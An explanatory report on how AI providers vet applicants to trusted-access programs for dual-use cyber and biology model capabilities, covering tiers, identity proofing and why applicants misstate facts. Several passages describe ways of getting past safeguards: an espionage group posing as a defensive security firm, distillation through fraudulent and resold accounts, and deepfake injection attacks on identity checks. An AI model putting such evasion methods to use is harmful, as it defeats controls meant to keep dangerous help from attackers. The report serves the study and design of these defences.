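# Verifying applicants and projects in dual-use AI access programs

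## Restricted AI access and what an applicant declares

In a trusted access program, an AI provider (the company or other body that hosts the model) relaxes a model's safeguards, or opens a stronger model, for approved applicants only. Such programs have developed around biology and cybersecurity, where the most capable models can give help that vaccine researchers and network defenders need but that weapon makers and intruders could also use. Providers block much of that help by default, so people who want it have to apply, and the provider has to decide whether each application is true. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both run such programs, and both changed them several times in 2026.

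### Dual-use help

Help is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic notes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If they had asked an AI model for help, they would have been asking about a toxin. One of the five biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report was also about toxins. It involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

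OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a two-sentence cybersecurity request whose wording doesn't show whether it came from a thief or a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its systems before criminals do. The request is for a program that gets past the prompts of Keychain, the password store on Apple computers, and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. Cookies keep a user logged in to websites, so a thief who has them may be able to take over the user's accounts. A tester might want the same program to show the client what an intruder on one laptop could reach. OpenAI gave the request to four combinations of model and access level, and only GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, a model that OpenAI reserves for its highest access level, complied.

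A longer request does not show that a project is legitimate, because the requester also writes the context, and anyone can claim that a server's owner has agreed to a test. According to Leong, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people with harmful projects rarely ask a model for a bioweapon, and that the danger comes from small, specialized pieces of assistance. Another case in the September report began with a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus. The subject had already raised concern, but the applicants appeared to be civilian researchers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* reports that Anthropic found the work was to take place at a military facility.

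Checking the text of a request is still useful. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the filter that screens biology questions to its Fable 5 model, and in its own tests the number of interrupted conversations fell by about 85%. The drop came from harmless requests, such as questions about lab results or symptoms. The retrained filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. A better filter can more reliably distinguish a patient's questions from a virologist's, but the provider needs information from outside the conversation to know what the virologist is working on and for whom.

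### From default block to relaxed safeguards

The default block is usually enforced by classifiers, smaller automated systems that check what a user asks and what the model produces. When a classifier flags an exchange with Fable 5, the software passes the request to an older, less capable model. OpenAI also screens requests at the system level, and it has trained its general models to refuse some requests, which they do even when the screening is off.

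A security professional who keeps running into these blocks can ask for access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the applicant signs in to a portal from the account that will use the model and applies as a business or an individual. The applicant then verifies their identity, describes the security work, attests to certain protections on the account and accepts the program's terms. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for the lowest of its three tiers and within two weeks for the middle one. It sets no target for the highest tier, where it reviews each organization together with the US government. A refused applicant may try again after seven days. In larger organizations, approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on access for a particular workspace or role. In OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, an approved organization also starts with the relaxed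 setting off.

How much an approval unlocks depends heavily on the tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated, multistage cyber operations. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the lowest tier, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the middle tier, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. OpenAI reports a similar pattern for a set of requests for advanced offensive techniques. Its general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5% under standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, the lower tier. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, available through the upper tier, Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. The providers ran these tests themselves, and the tests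 consist of attack tasks, so they don't measure how useful the lower tiers are to defenders. They do show that an attacker would gain much more from a false application to Red Team Access or Daybreak Red than to the tiers below them.

Some uses remain prohibited after approval. In every tier of its cyber program, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it fails), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Approval for cybersecurity does not change the biology safeguards. According to *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI's program for life-science institutions permits more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block output associated with weaponization.

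A classifier can recognize ransomware in a prompt, but other limits depend on facts it cannot determine that way. OpenAI counts dual-use activity as abuse when the user has no authorization for it or exceeds the authorization given. The same command can therefore be permitted against one server and forbidden against another, depending on what the user and each server's owner have agreed.

The provider relies on the declared scope, which is the applicant's statement of what the access is for, who will use it and who will benefit. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email of September 2, 2026, told an applicant that the company had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses the applicant had described, for one account only. Anthropic would no longer block, by default, dual-use activities such as basic penetration testing, red teaming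 (simulated attacks) and bug bounty work (searching for flaws that a company pays outsiders to report). Because these are whole categories of work, the relaxed safeguards will let through similar tests of other systems even if the applicant declared only one test of one system, and only the rules forbid those other tests.

### The claims inside an application

An application looks like a single statement, and a provider answers it with a single yes or no. It contains at least six claims:

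1. The person is real and is the one applying.
2. The person belongs to the organization.
3. The person may apply on the organization's behalf.
4. The organization is what the application describes.
5. The project is real and needs this access.
6. Only the named users will use it.

The programs cover all six, and the higher tiers require more proof. To verify the person, Anthropic requires a government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. Applicants should use an account on their organization's email domain if it has one, and only an owner or administrator of the organization's account may submit the application. The application gives the organization's legal name, address and registration number, and describes the project's work. In the middle and upper tiers, only members of the team named in the application get access, up to 75 people in the middle tier and 25 in the upper. OpenAI's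 *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists "verifiable identity, organizational affiliation, and authority to apply" as one requirement and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission as another.

An application makes several claims, and some can be true while others are false. In an invented example, Joan Pryce applies on behalf of Calder Testing, a penetration testing firm, and declares that a team of six will test the billing system of a regional water company.

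An applicant's passport is genuine and her face matches it, but her stated affiliation with Calder is false. She left in March and is writing from a work mailbox that nobody has closed.

Suppose instead that she does work there, as a junior tester. Her managers have never discussed the program, and she has borrowed a colleague's administrator login to fill in the form. She has stated her affiliation truthfully but has no authority to apply on her employer's behalf.

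Alternatively, the applicant may have founded Calder and have full authority to sign on its behalf. The firm has a registration number and a professional-looking website, but it is not a testing firm, because it has never had a client and employs nobody who could test anything.

Suppose Calder is a respected firm with ten years of work behind it, but the water company has only asked for a quote and signed nothing. The project in the application then does not exist. The claim can also be partly true. If the contract is signed but covers only a review of source code, the project is real but does not need restricted access, because Anthropic's generally available models can do that work without any approval.

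Finally, suppose the contract covers a full simulated attack, which the default safeguards would block. Everything Pryce declares is true on the day she applies. In the second week the team falls behind, and she gives her login to a subcontractor the provider has never heard of.

Each version contains a misstatement, meaning a declaration that is false, incomplete, too broad or out of date, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. The junior tester, for example, may think she is doing her employer a favor. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a customer who fails to report in writing that an answer has changed is in material breach of the agreement, just as if the answer had been false from the start.

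Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A passport helps show that Pryce exists, and an entry in a company register helps show that Calder does, but neither is evidence about the water company. Identity, employment, authority and the nature of the firm are facts on the day of the application, and a provider can in principle look them up. The claim that only named users will have access is a promise about the coming months, so no document yet exists to confirm it. The claim about the project falls in between, because a contract that is genuine today may be finished by spring.

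Not every applicant makes all six claims. A bug bounty hunter or open-source maintainer who applies alone has no employer to describe, so the provider can assess only the person and the project. Both companies limit individuals to the lower tier. Anthropic admits them only to Defense Access, and OpenAI accepts individual applications for Daybreak Blue but not for Red.

The promise about users is harder to define when a firm serves clients. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to extend their access to third parties and directs those who want to serve outsiders to a separate partner program. Anthropic requires an additional approval for each service. It accepts services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and deliver finished work, and defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. Products that let customers prompt the model cannot yet get approval. Pryce's test for the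 water company is client work, so she would need two approvals under these rules.

### How providers came to ask

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that use its models through the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. A representative had to present an official identity document, and one document could verify only one organization every 90 days. heise online's *AI access only with verification* reported that the check unlocked future models and did not affect access to existing ones. OpenAI said it introduced the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*, Avivah Litan of the research firm Gartner called the measure a "baby step". She noted that it verified organizations but not their individual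 users, and that criminals can hijack the credentials of a user who has passed every check. An identity document also doesn't show what the organization does or why it wants the model.

OpenAI has a special access program for life-science institutions. Only selected institutions with a service agreement can take part. Before granting access, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. The program has no published start date, but OpenAI links it to the July 2025 safety documentation for its agent product.

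The cybersecurity programs started with well-known organizations. On April 7, 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported that Anthropic was opening its unreleased Claude Mythos model to selected firms for defensive work, an effort named Project Glasswing. Ten days later Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names*, listed the first participants in OpenAI's counterpart, including Bank of America, Cisco and CrowdStrike. A provider does not need to check that such organizations exist, but it does need to check small testing firms and lone researchers, and both companies moved toward accepting these applicants during the year. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI unveiled Daybreak in May with three levels of access and stronger identity checks for the most permissive level. In August OpenAI introduced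 the Blue and Red tiers and announced that individual users would need hardware security keys, physical devices that make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account.

Anthropic had been running the Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level of access, alongside Glasswing. On October 6, 2026, it merged the two into a program with three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access, and Specialized Access for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). According to Help Net Security, Glasswing members enter the highest tier without a new review for the models they already use. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which relaxes the biology safeguards for professionals in that field.

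By late November 2026, OpenAI had narrowed the access it gives its lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Blue users get its newest general models, GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol, with standard safeguards, which OpenAI relaxes only for Red users. The specialized model GPT‑6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Google DeepMind may soon become the third developer to face the same questions about its applicants. It will look to provide trusted access to its Gemini models as part of its work with the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the United Kingdom set up in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

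## Why applicants misstate their organization or project

A provider that notices a misstatement still doesn't know whether the applicant's work is dangerous. Calder Testing and Joan Pryce, the invented firm and tester, could make any of the four kinds of misstatement for an innocent reason or a bad one.

| Form | With harmless work behind it | With harmful work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| False | Pryce has left Calder but still names it as her employer, because individuals can't get the higher tiers. She tests only systems whose owners have hired her. | An extortionist names Calder as his employer and has never worked there. |
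| Omitted | Calder leaves out the water company's name because the contract requires secrecy. | Calder leaves out that its client doesn't own the systems it wants tested. |
| Too broad | Calder declares "penetration testing" to avoid a new application for every contract. | Calder declares "penetration testing" so that a break-in at a competitor will pass as part of it. |
| Out of date | The contract has ended, and the team is repeating two tests in its own lab to finish the report. | The contract has ended, and a tester keeps entering the client's systems to sell what he finds. |

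False statements often conceal ordinary work. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a 30-day sweep of activity linked to what the company calls adversarial state institutions. Investigators found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. A scientist in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve has to hide that location to use Claude for any subject, so the false location is weak evidence of what the scientist is researching.

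True statements can also hide harmful work. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If this is true, he could have applied to a cyber program as a bug bounty hunter and cited a real record of bounty payments.

An applicant may be sincere and still wrong about the project. Anthropic notes that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program, thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the program's real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle. A junior microbiologist there could have described her project honestly on an access form, and a reviewer who correctly judged her to be honest would have approved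 access for a weapons program.

### Hostile and commercial motives

Attackers lie because a truthful application would be rejected. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an espionage group it calls GTG-1002 had posed to Claude as staff of a legitimate cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Fortune (2025) says the company identified the group with high confidence as Chinese and state-sponsored. The case shows that a capable attacker chose the same description an honest penetration tester would give. However, the group gave that description to the model and not on an application form, so the case doesn't show that it would pass a review.

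Other people lie to get something they could sell or copy. The largest documented campaigns involve distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can distill those models without permission to acquire abilities that would take much more time and money to develop independently.

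Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was just under 700 exchanges per account, which may not look strange on any single account. An investigator can see the pattern when hundreds of accounts send variations of the same prompt.

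The labs had a reason to misstate who they were because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. They used commercial proxy services, which resell access through networks of false accounts. Anthropic said that fraudsters setting up such accounts most commonly exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations, and that it had tightened verification for all three. It gave no breakdown, so the number of accounts that came in as security researchers is unknown. One plausible inference is that fraudsters chose these routes because students, independent researchers and new companies often have little public record, so a provider that wants to admit them has to accept limited evidence.

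By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs since its first disclosure. These counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it names. It bases them on evidence such as shared payment methods, network addresses and request metadata, and in some of the February cases on confirmation from industry partners.

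A lab that poses as a security researcher may not be seeking dangerous capabilities. Most of the distillation traffic concerned coding, reasoning and software tool use, and a reviewer looking for signs of an attack would have found none there. But commercial and dangerous uses can overlap. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese lab Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged their safeguards weaker.

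All of the campaigns in the September report targeted models that were open to the public. Anthropic had seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not public. Vetting may have kept the labs out, or the public models may have been easier to reach and good enough. Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program, even the one for individuals, now includes newer Mythos models, so applicants have an incentive to lie for a stronger model as well as for looser safeguards.

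Resale breaks the promise that only named users will have access. One account in the September report looked like a single customer but served more than a dozen unrelated ones, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. That researcher may never have told Anthropic anything, because the reseller had opened the account. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent, apparently to collect its users' exchanges. A check could confirm that such a company exists without revealing who owns it.

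An account can have hidden users even if the applicant told the truth. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential its software uses to reach the model, and used it for roughly three weeks. Everything the company had told the provider could have been true.

Undeclared work for clients is a more everyday commercial problem. Anthropic treats serving customers without the additional approval as grounds for removal from the Cyber Verification Program. Some firms will leave clients out deliberately, to avoid the extra application or to start billing sooner. Others may easily assume that approval for the middle tier covers client work, because the tier is meant for penetration testing firms, among others, and those firms work mostly for clients. Anthropic's guidance addresses whether it does and answers, "Not by itself." It is a safe inference that some firms will still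 get this wrong.

### Ordinary motives

Researchers who complain in public about access programs describe obstacles but don't admit to lying on an application. Few people would admit that under their own account name. Their posts are evidence that applicants feel pressure to misstate their organization or project, but we can only infer from this that some do.

Biologists most often complain that they have no institution that can apply for them. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a virologist in Taiwan writes that their university has no institutional account or the budget for one, so researchers pay for personal accounts themselves. A doctoral student in the United States, with five years in immunology, uses a personal account that the department pays for and can't see why an individual who has already shown ID may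 not apply. Another poster says that paying for a personal account is the most common arrangement in the life sciences. In another thread, *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a researcher has the impression that trusted access is available only in the United States or is hard for individuals to get.

That impression is partly right for at least one product. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement can request the company's life-science model, and academic labs at US universities have their own plan. The virologist in Taiwan has a real employer and apparently a real project, but not the required agreement. Someone in that position could borrow a company's account or register a company that exists only on paper. But the posters mostly talk about leaving. The virologist writes about having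 to switch to other AI services, and a diabetes researcher plans to go back to Claude.

Applicants can also misstate their affiliation by filling in the wrong form. *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another forum thread, describes a security researcher at a large company who wanted to use OpenAI's coding tool for personal research. The researcher passed the identity check but repeatedly failed the application, and suspected the cause was having filled in the form for organizations before noticing the one for individuals. OpenAI's representative didn't confirm this. The mistake is easy to understand, because the researcher did have an employer, but it would have attached the employer's name to a project the employer had nothing to do with.

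Anthropic's requirements leave similar gaps. A small testing firm applying for Red Team Access can show accreditation, recent credit for finding a vulnerability or comparable proof. If it has none of these, it needs a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. A competent tester who works alone, or who founded the firm ten months ago, can't meet those requirements. Someone working alone could get around the two-tester rule by naming a friend as the second tester. No one has reported doing so, but the rule gives people doing legitimate work a reason to lie.

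Fear of refusal has better evidence behind it, though from another field. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards (IRBs) approve research on human subjects. *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006) covers an anonymous survey by Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher in which lead researchers admitted to deceiving boards they thought unjust. In *The IRB paradox* (2005), Keith-Spiegel and Koocher argue that boards' excessive zeal to protect can encourage misconduct, because researchers who feel unfairly treated may turn to deception, which boards will rarely detect. *More Than Cheating* (2021) cites surveys of clinical researchers indicating that deception is common, from leaving out information to outright lying.

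The pressure to lie should be weaker in AI access programs than in board review, because a biologist whom one AI company refuses can often try another, while a researcher who needs a board's approval can't lawfully run the study without it. But the AI programs share some of the features Keith-Spiegel and Koocher warn about. OpenAI's representative told the security researcher that the company couldn't explain the result and that the program, at that time, allowed neither retries nor appeals. An applicant who expects a single chance and no explanation has a reason to describe the project as blandly as possible. OpenAI tells biology applicants that inaccurate, misleading or incomplete information may delay or prevent approval, but someone who thinks the truthful answer will certainly fail may accept that risk.

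Confidentiality produces omissions more than falsehoods. A researcher who builds decoys to distract automated hacking tools asked on the same forum whether OpenAI's cyber program would permit the work. *Congnitive Diversion Research in Adversarial Intelligence* describes the project openly, but the researcher was reluctant to hand over identity documents only to learn that the project was outside the program's scope. Applicants might also withhold details because they fear losing an unpublished idea to a company that does its own research, or because a testing contract forbids naming the client, but both explanations are inferences. Anthropic accommodates testers under such contracts by accepting redacted test reports and redacted statements of work.

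A project kept vague for legitimate confidentiality can look identical from outside to one kept vague to hide harmful work. In one of the biology cases in the September report, a researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins deliberately vague in quarterly progress reports for a national research program. Anthropic doesn't claim to know why, and says it does not assert that any of the scientists in these cases intended harm. Someone hiding a weapons project would give that instruction, and so might someone worried that a rival lab would read the report.

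Finally, researchers often don't know at the start where their work will lead. No researcher's account ties this to an application, but the venom case in the September report is an example of the problem. The project began as an atlas of venom peptides, with painkillers and antidepressants among its goals. The researcher then developed it into an automated system for optimizing the properties of toxins, which could yield drugs or paralyzing agents. "An atlas of venoms for drug discovery" would have been an accurate declaration early on but seriously incomplete later. An applicant who expects the project to change may declare something very broad, like "peptide research", which stays true for longer but gives the reviewer almost nothing to assess.

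### What a clearer form can fix

A better form would prevent many of the misstatements that honest people make. A firm that has to answer "Will any of this work be for clients?" on the first page is less likely to leave out client work by accident. An employee with a private project needs a place to name the employer and state that the employer is not involved. Someone bound by a contract could mark the client's name as withheld and offer a redacted document, so the reviewer can see what is missing and ask about it. The researcher with the decoys could have asked about scope before sending a passport.

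Applicants whose work changes direction could state what the project will not involve, such as particular systems or organisms, and report when they want to go beyond those limits. They would need a way to update their answers. OpenAI's biology terms already require customers to report changes in writing. Applicants to Anthropic's cyber program can download their answers after submission but not edit them. An update rule helps people who want to comply, but those who would rather not report a change will stay quiet unless they expect the provider to notice.

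Clearer wording doesn't help the virologist without an institutional account, who understands the requirement but can't meet it. The doctoral student on the forum proposes other evidence, which the provider would renew each year: a background check, transcripts or grant numbers, an automatic search for published papers, and a questionnaire. All of it except the questionnaire comes from records the applicant doesn't control. This evidence would support the applicant's case and remove the main reason to invent an affiliation.

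A precise form may even help people who intend to deceive, because it shows them which answers lead to approval. Explaining refusals has the same effect, so a provider that wants to treat honest applicants fairly also gives dishonest ones some help. Providers can counter this by requiring evidence that is hard to produce on demand. Anthropic asks for links to sources it can check independently, such as public registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

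In the distillation cases, too, the evidence that exposed the labs came from outside their own declarations. Anthropic traced Moonshot's accounts by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff, and it checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published product plans. In the chikungunya case, the grant application contained the clue to the military institute. Documents written for a funder or client can contain facts that the same person would leave off an access form, because the funder or client needs them. A contract or grant proposal that predates the access application is therefore better evidence for a reviewer than a project description written for that application.

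Even those papers would not have exposed Biopreparat if its managers had kept the work's purpose out of them. When an applicant doesn't know what the project is for, the provider can find out only from someone who knows the institute and its sponsors.

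## The case for checking the person and the organization first

A provider could start its review of Joan Pryce's application by checking who she is and whether Calder Testing exists, or by asking the water company whether it wants a test. OpenAI and Anthropic check the person and the organization first. They also ask for a description of the work, but most of the documents they require concern the applicant.

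The main argument for this order is that a provider can hold someone to a promise only if it knows who made it. OpenAI's *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui*, the Lithuanian version of an application form for the program now called Daybreak, sets out the contract in English. The customer warrants that the form is true and takes responsibility for all activity under its approved credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the terms, the customer must cover what OpenAI owes to third parties, without the usual limits on liability. Such a contract gives a testing firm with assets to lose good reason to supervise its staff, but it doesn't deter an applicant who signs with an invented name.

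Identification also makes a ban harder to get around. Someone banned from an anonymous account can return within an hour using a new email address. If the provider keeps a verified face or document number, it can look for the same person among later applicants.

Identity checks also make misuse harder, especially for people who need many accounts. In February, Anthropic accused three labs of using approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation. If each account had required a different living person with a genuine document, the labs would have had to recruit or impersonate thousands of people, or push far more traffic through fewer accounts, where it would have been easier to notice. Identity checks are a much smaller obstacle for a state-backed group that needs one account for one project, because it only has to find one cooperative person who can pass them.

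Another argument for checks is that they allow providers to release more. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but presents them, together with the company's other safeguards, as the reason OpenAI can offer riskier capabilities to more defenders. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. OpenAI's later *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits the company to subsidizing $1 billion of access, with priority for water utilities, grid operators, community banks, open-source maintainers and others with small security budgets. The company could hardly make that offer if it couldn't check that applicants are who they claim to be.

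OpenAI says the checks reduce misuse but gives no figure. It also doesn't treat a verified identity as enough for its strongest models. For individuals in Daybreak Blue, it relaxes the safeguards on GPT‑6 Sol and GPT‑6 Luna, but not those on the newer GPT‑6.2 models.

### How a provider checks a person

Identity proofing means establishing that a person exists and is the one applying. OpenAI's cyber program includes government ID and know-your-customer (KYC) checks for individual applicants, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. KYC comes from banking, where banks must establish who a customer is and monitor whether the customer's activity fits that identity. Anthropic asks to see the physical ID rather than a photocopy.

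The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes identity-proofing guidance for federal agencies that other organizations can also adopt. The current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), defines three identity assurance levels (IALs). IAL1 requires at least one acceptable document and is meant to stop mass enrollment and invented identities. IAL2 requires more evidence and is meant to stop basic forgery, the use of stolen documents and attacks on particular people. Software can run the whole check remotely at both levels. IAL3 adds an on-site session with a trained agent, so an applicant who takes a selfie at home can't reach it, however good the software is. The agent may take part by video if the applicant uses a kiosk that the identity service controls. The service also keeps a biometric sample, such as a facial image.

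The check starts with a document, which Temoshok and colleagues grade as fair, strong or superior depending on how carefully the issuer established the holder's identity and how well others can validate the result. A physical driver's license is strong, while a company ID card is only fair. IAL2 requires one superior document, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair. A driver's license is on Anthropic's list of acceptable IDs, but on its own it meets the document rule for IAL1 and not for IAL2. An electronic passport can count as superior if the checker verifies the digital signature on its data, but counts as strong at most if the checker only inspects the printed page.

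The provider must then check whether the document is genuine. Software examines its security features and compares the printed details with those in the barcode or machine-readable strip. The checker also compares the name, document number and other details with the issuer's records, or with a source that draws on them. The guidelines allow an automated scanner to accept up to 10% of forged documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. These are upper limits, not typical results, but repeated attempts improve a forger's chances. If each attempt were independent, a forger with seven fake documents would have a 52% chance of getting at least one past a scanner that accepted 10% of forgeries. Checking official records should catch many of the fakes the scanner misses, unless the forger has copied a real person's details. A genuine document may also be stolen, so the provider still doesn't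 know whether it belongs to the applicant.

The provider asks for a live image. Software first tries to confirm that the image shows a living person and not, for example, a photograph or a mask. Under the guidelines, it must let through fewer than 7% of such impostor attempts.

Generative AI lets attackers bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which they insert a fabricated video or document image between the camera and the software that examines it. Temoshok and colleagues warn that all types of remote proofing are in some way vulnerable, including a video call with a human agent. Their guidelines require identity services to look for virtual cameras and signs of manipulation. On video calls, agents must also make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. Live capture of the document and tests for a living face make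 injection attacks harder, but Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that these measures don't cover every case.

Next, the software compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document. The guidelines permit one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false rejection in 100. Error rates for a demographic group may be no more than 25% worse than those for the whole population. A stranger who finds Pryce's passport on a train will almost certainly fail this comparison. The limit on false matches doesn't protect against a fabricated video of Pryce, because a good fake shows her face and the software should match it. It also doesn't help when someone deceives the real Pryce into taking part. In an example from the guidelines, an attacker poses as a potential employer to obtain a victim's identity documents.

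Finally, the provider links the verified person to an account. NIST requires the service to send a notice to an address it has validated, so that people can object if someone else has used their identity. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key whose secret can't be copied, so a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. OpenAI gave existing users until October 1, 2026 to comply. It can withdraw approval from anyone whose account no longer has a qualifying key, and that person must repeat the identity check to regain access.

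FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key* argues that physical keys make a compromised account much harder and more expensive to create, validate and resell. The alliance promotes the technology, but the argument is plausible for accounts that criminals trade in bulk, because the seller would have to deliver a key with each one. Keys do less against the attack that Avivah Litan of Gartner described to IT Brew, in which criminals take over the machine where an approved user is logging in. An approved user can also still lend the key to a colleague.

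Providers can also make mistakes in their own checks. OpenAI reports that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their holders how to reapply. It didn't describe the issue, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had gained access without a proper check.

Even a perfect identity check would establish only who is applying. NIST's guidelines don't cover whether someone is entitled to a service. They list false claims, in which an attacker attaches untrue information to a legitimate identity, as a separate threat. Pryce's passport remains genuine after she leaves Calder, so checking it would not show that she had left.

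### How a provider checks an organization

NIST's guidelines cover only people, and comparing a face with a photograph doesn't work for a company. The provider has to rely on records about the company and evidence that the applicant controls something belonging to the company.

A reviewer can use a registration number to find Calder in a company register and compare its legal name and address with those in the application. A match is good evidence that someone filed the papers to create the company. The company may still have no clients, staff or premises, because people also register companies to reserve a name or to prepare for a business that never opens. Founders who plan a fraud can register a company too, since registration doesn't involve investigating what they intend to do. The register also doesn't always show who owns a company, which was the difficulty with MiniMax's alleged shell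 company.

Checking an address adds a little more information. NIST recommends checking whether a person's mailing address is a known virtual mailbox, and a provider could do the same for a company. The provider would have to interpret a match carefully, since a small testing firm whose staff all work from home has an ordinary reason to use a virtual mailbox.

An email from the company's own domain shows that the applicant controls a mailbox there. This is useful if the provider knows from another source that the domain belongs to Calder. Otherwise, an impostor can buy a similar domain and put a copy of Calder's website on it. Even then, a former employee whose work mailbox is still open can write from the real domain.

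Authority to apply is harder to establish. At OpenAI, any employee can start an enterprise application, but an administrator must approve and submit it, and Anthropic has a similar rule. These rules show that someone controls the account, but not that they hold a position in the company. Anthropic lets applicants create a new account to apply, and the person who creates it would normally become its administrator. The Lithuanian form adds a declaration that the signer has authority to act for the customer and has obtained all internal approvals. Calder's junior tester could tick that box without knowing that she needed anyone's approval. A provider would learn more by writing to one of Calder's directors at an address it found independently.

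A provider can also search sanctions lists, which name people and organizations that governments restrict business with. OpenAI's terms forbid assistance to sanctioned entities. A search can stop a listed company that applies under its own name, although a match may be someone else with the same name. Finding no match is weak evidence in favor of a new company, because a government can't list a company it hasn't heard of. A search for Calder and its directors would also miss a listed owner who had kept their name out of the records.

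Some questions about an organization have little to do with whether its application is true. When deciding whether to grant access, Anthropic considers the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels the organization to provide access, according to an October 2026 version of its guidance. It is also more cautious about organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore turn down a firm that answered every question truthfully, because of where it operates or whom it serves.

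### Evidence for Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for more evidence when they want more dangerous access, and the kind of evidence depends on the kind of applicant. Every applicant also describes their security work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence | Security controls the applicant attests to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Multi-factor login; API keys replaced at least every seven days |
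| Defense Access | Organizations | Legal name, address and registration number, plus an identity check of the person applying | As for individuals |
| Red Team Access | In-house red teams | Everything for Defense Access, plus proof of a security program; the testing team's name, lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and certified testers, public work or a redacted test report | Phishing-resistant login; API keys replaced at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; company-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks |
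| Red Team Access | Government red teams | As for in-house teams, without the proof of a security program | As for in-house teams |
| Red Team Access | Established testing firms | Everything for Defense Access, plus one industry credential in the firm's own name | As for in-house teams |
| Red Team Access | Smaller testing firms without such a credential | Everything for Defense Access, plus a registration at least one year old; public information about the firm's testing services; two testers with offensive security certifications; and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months | As for in-house teams |
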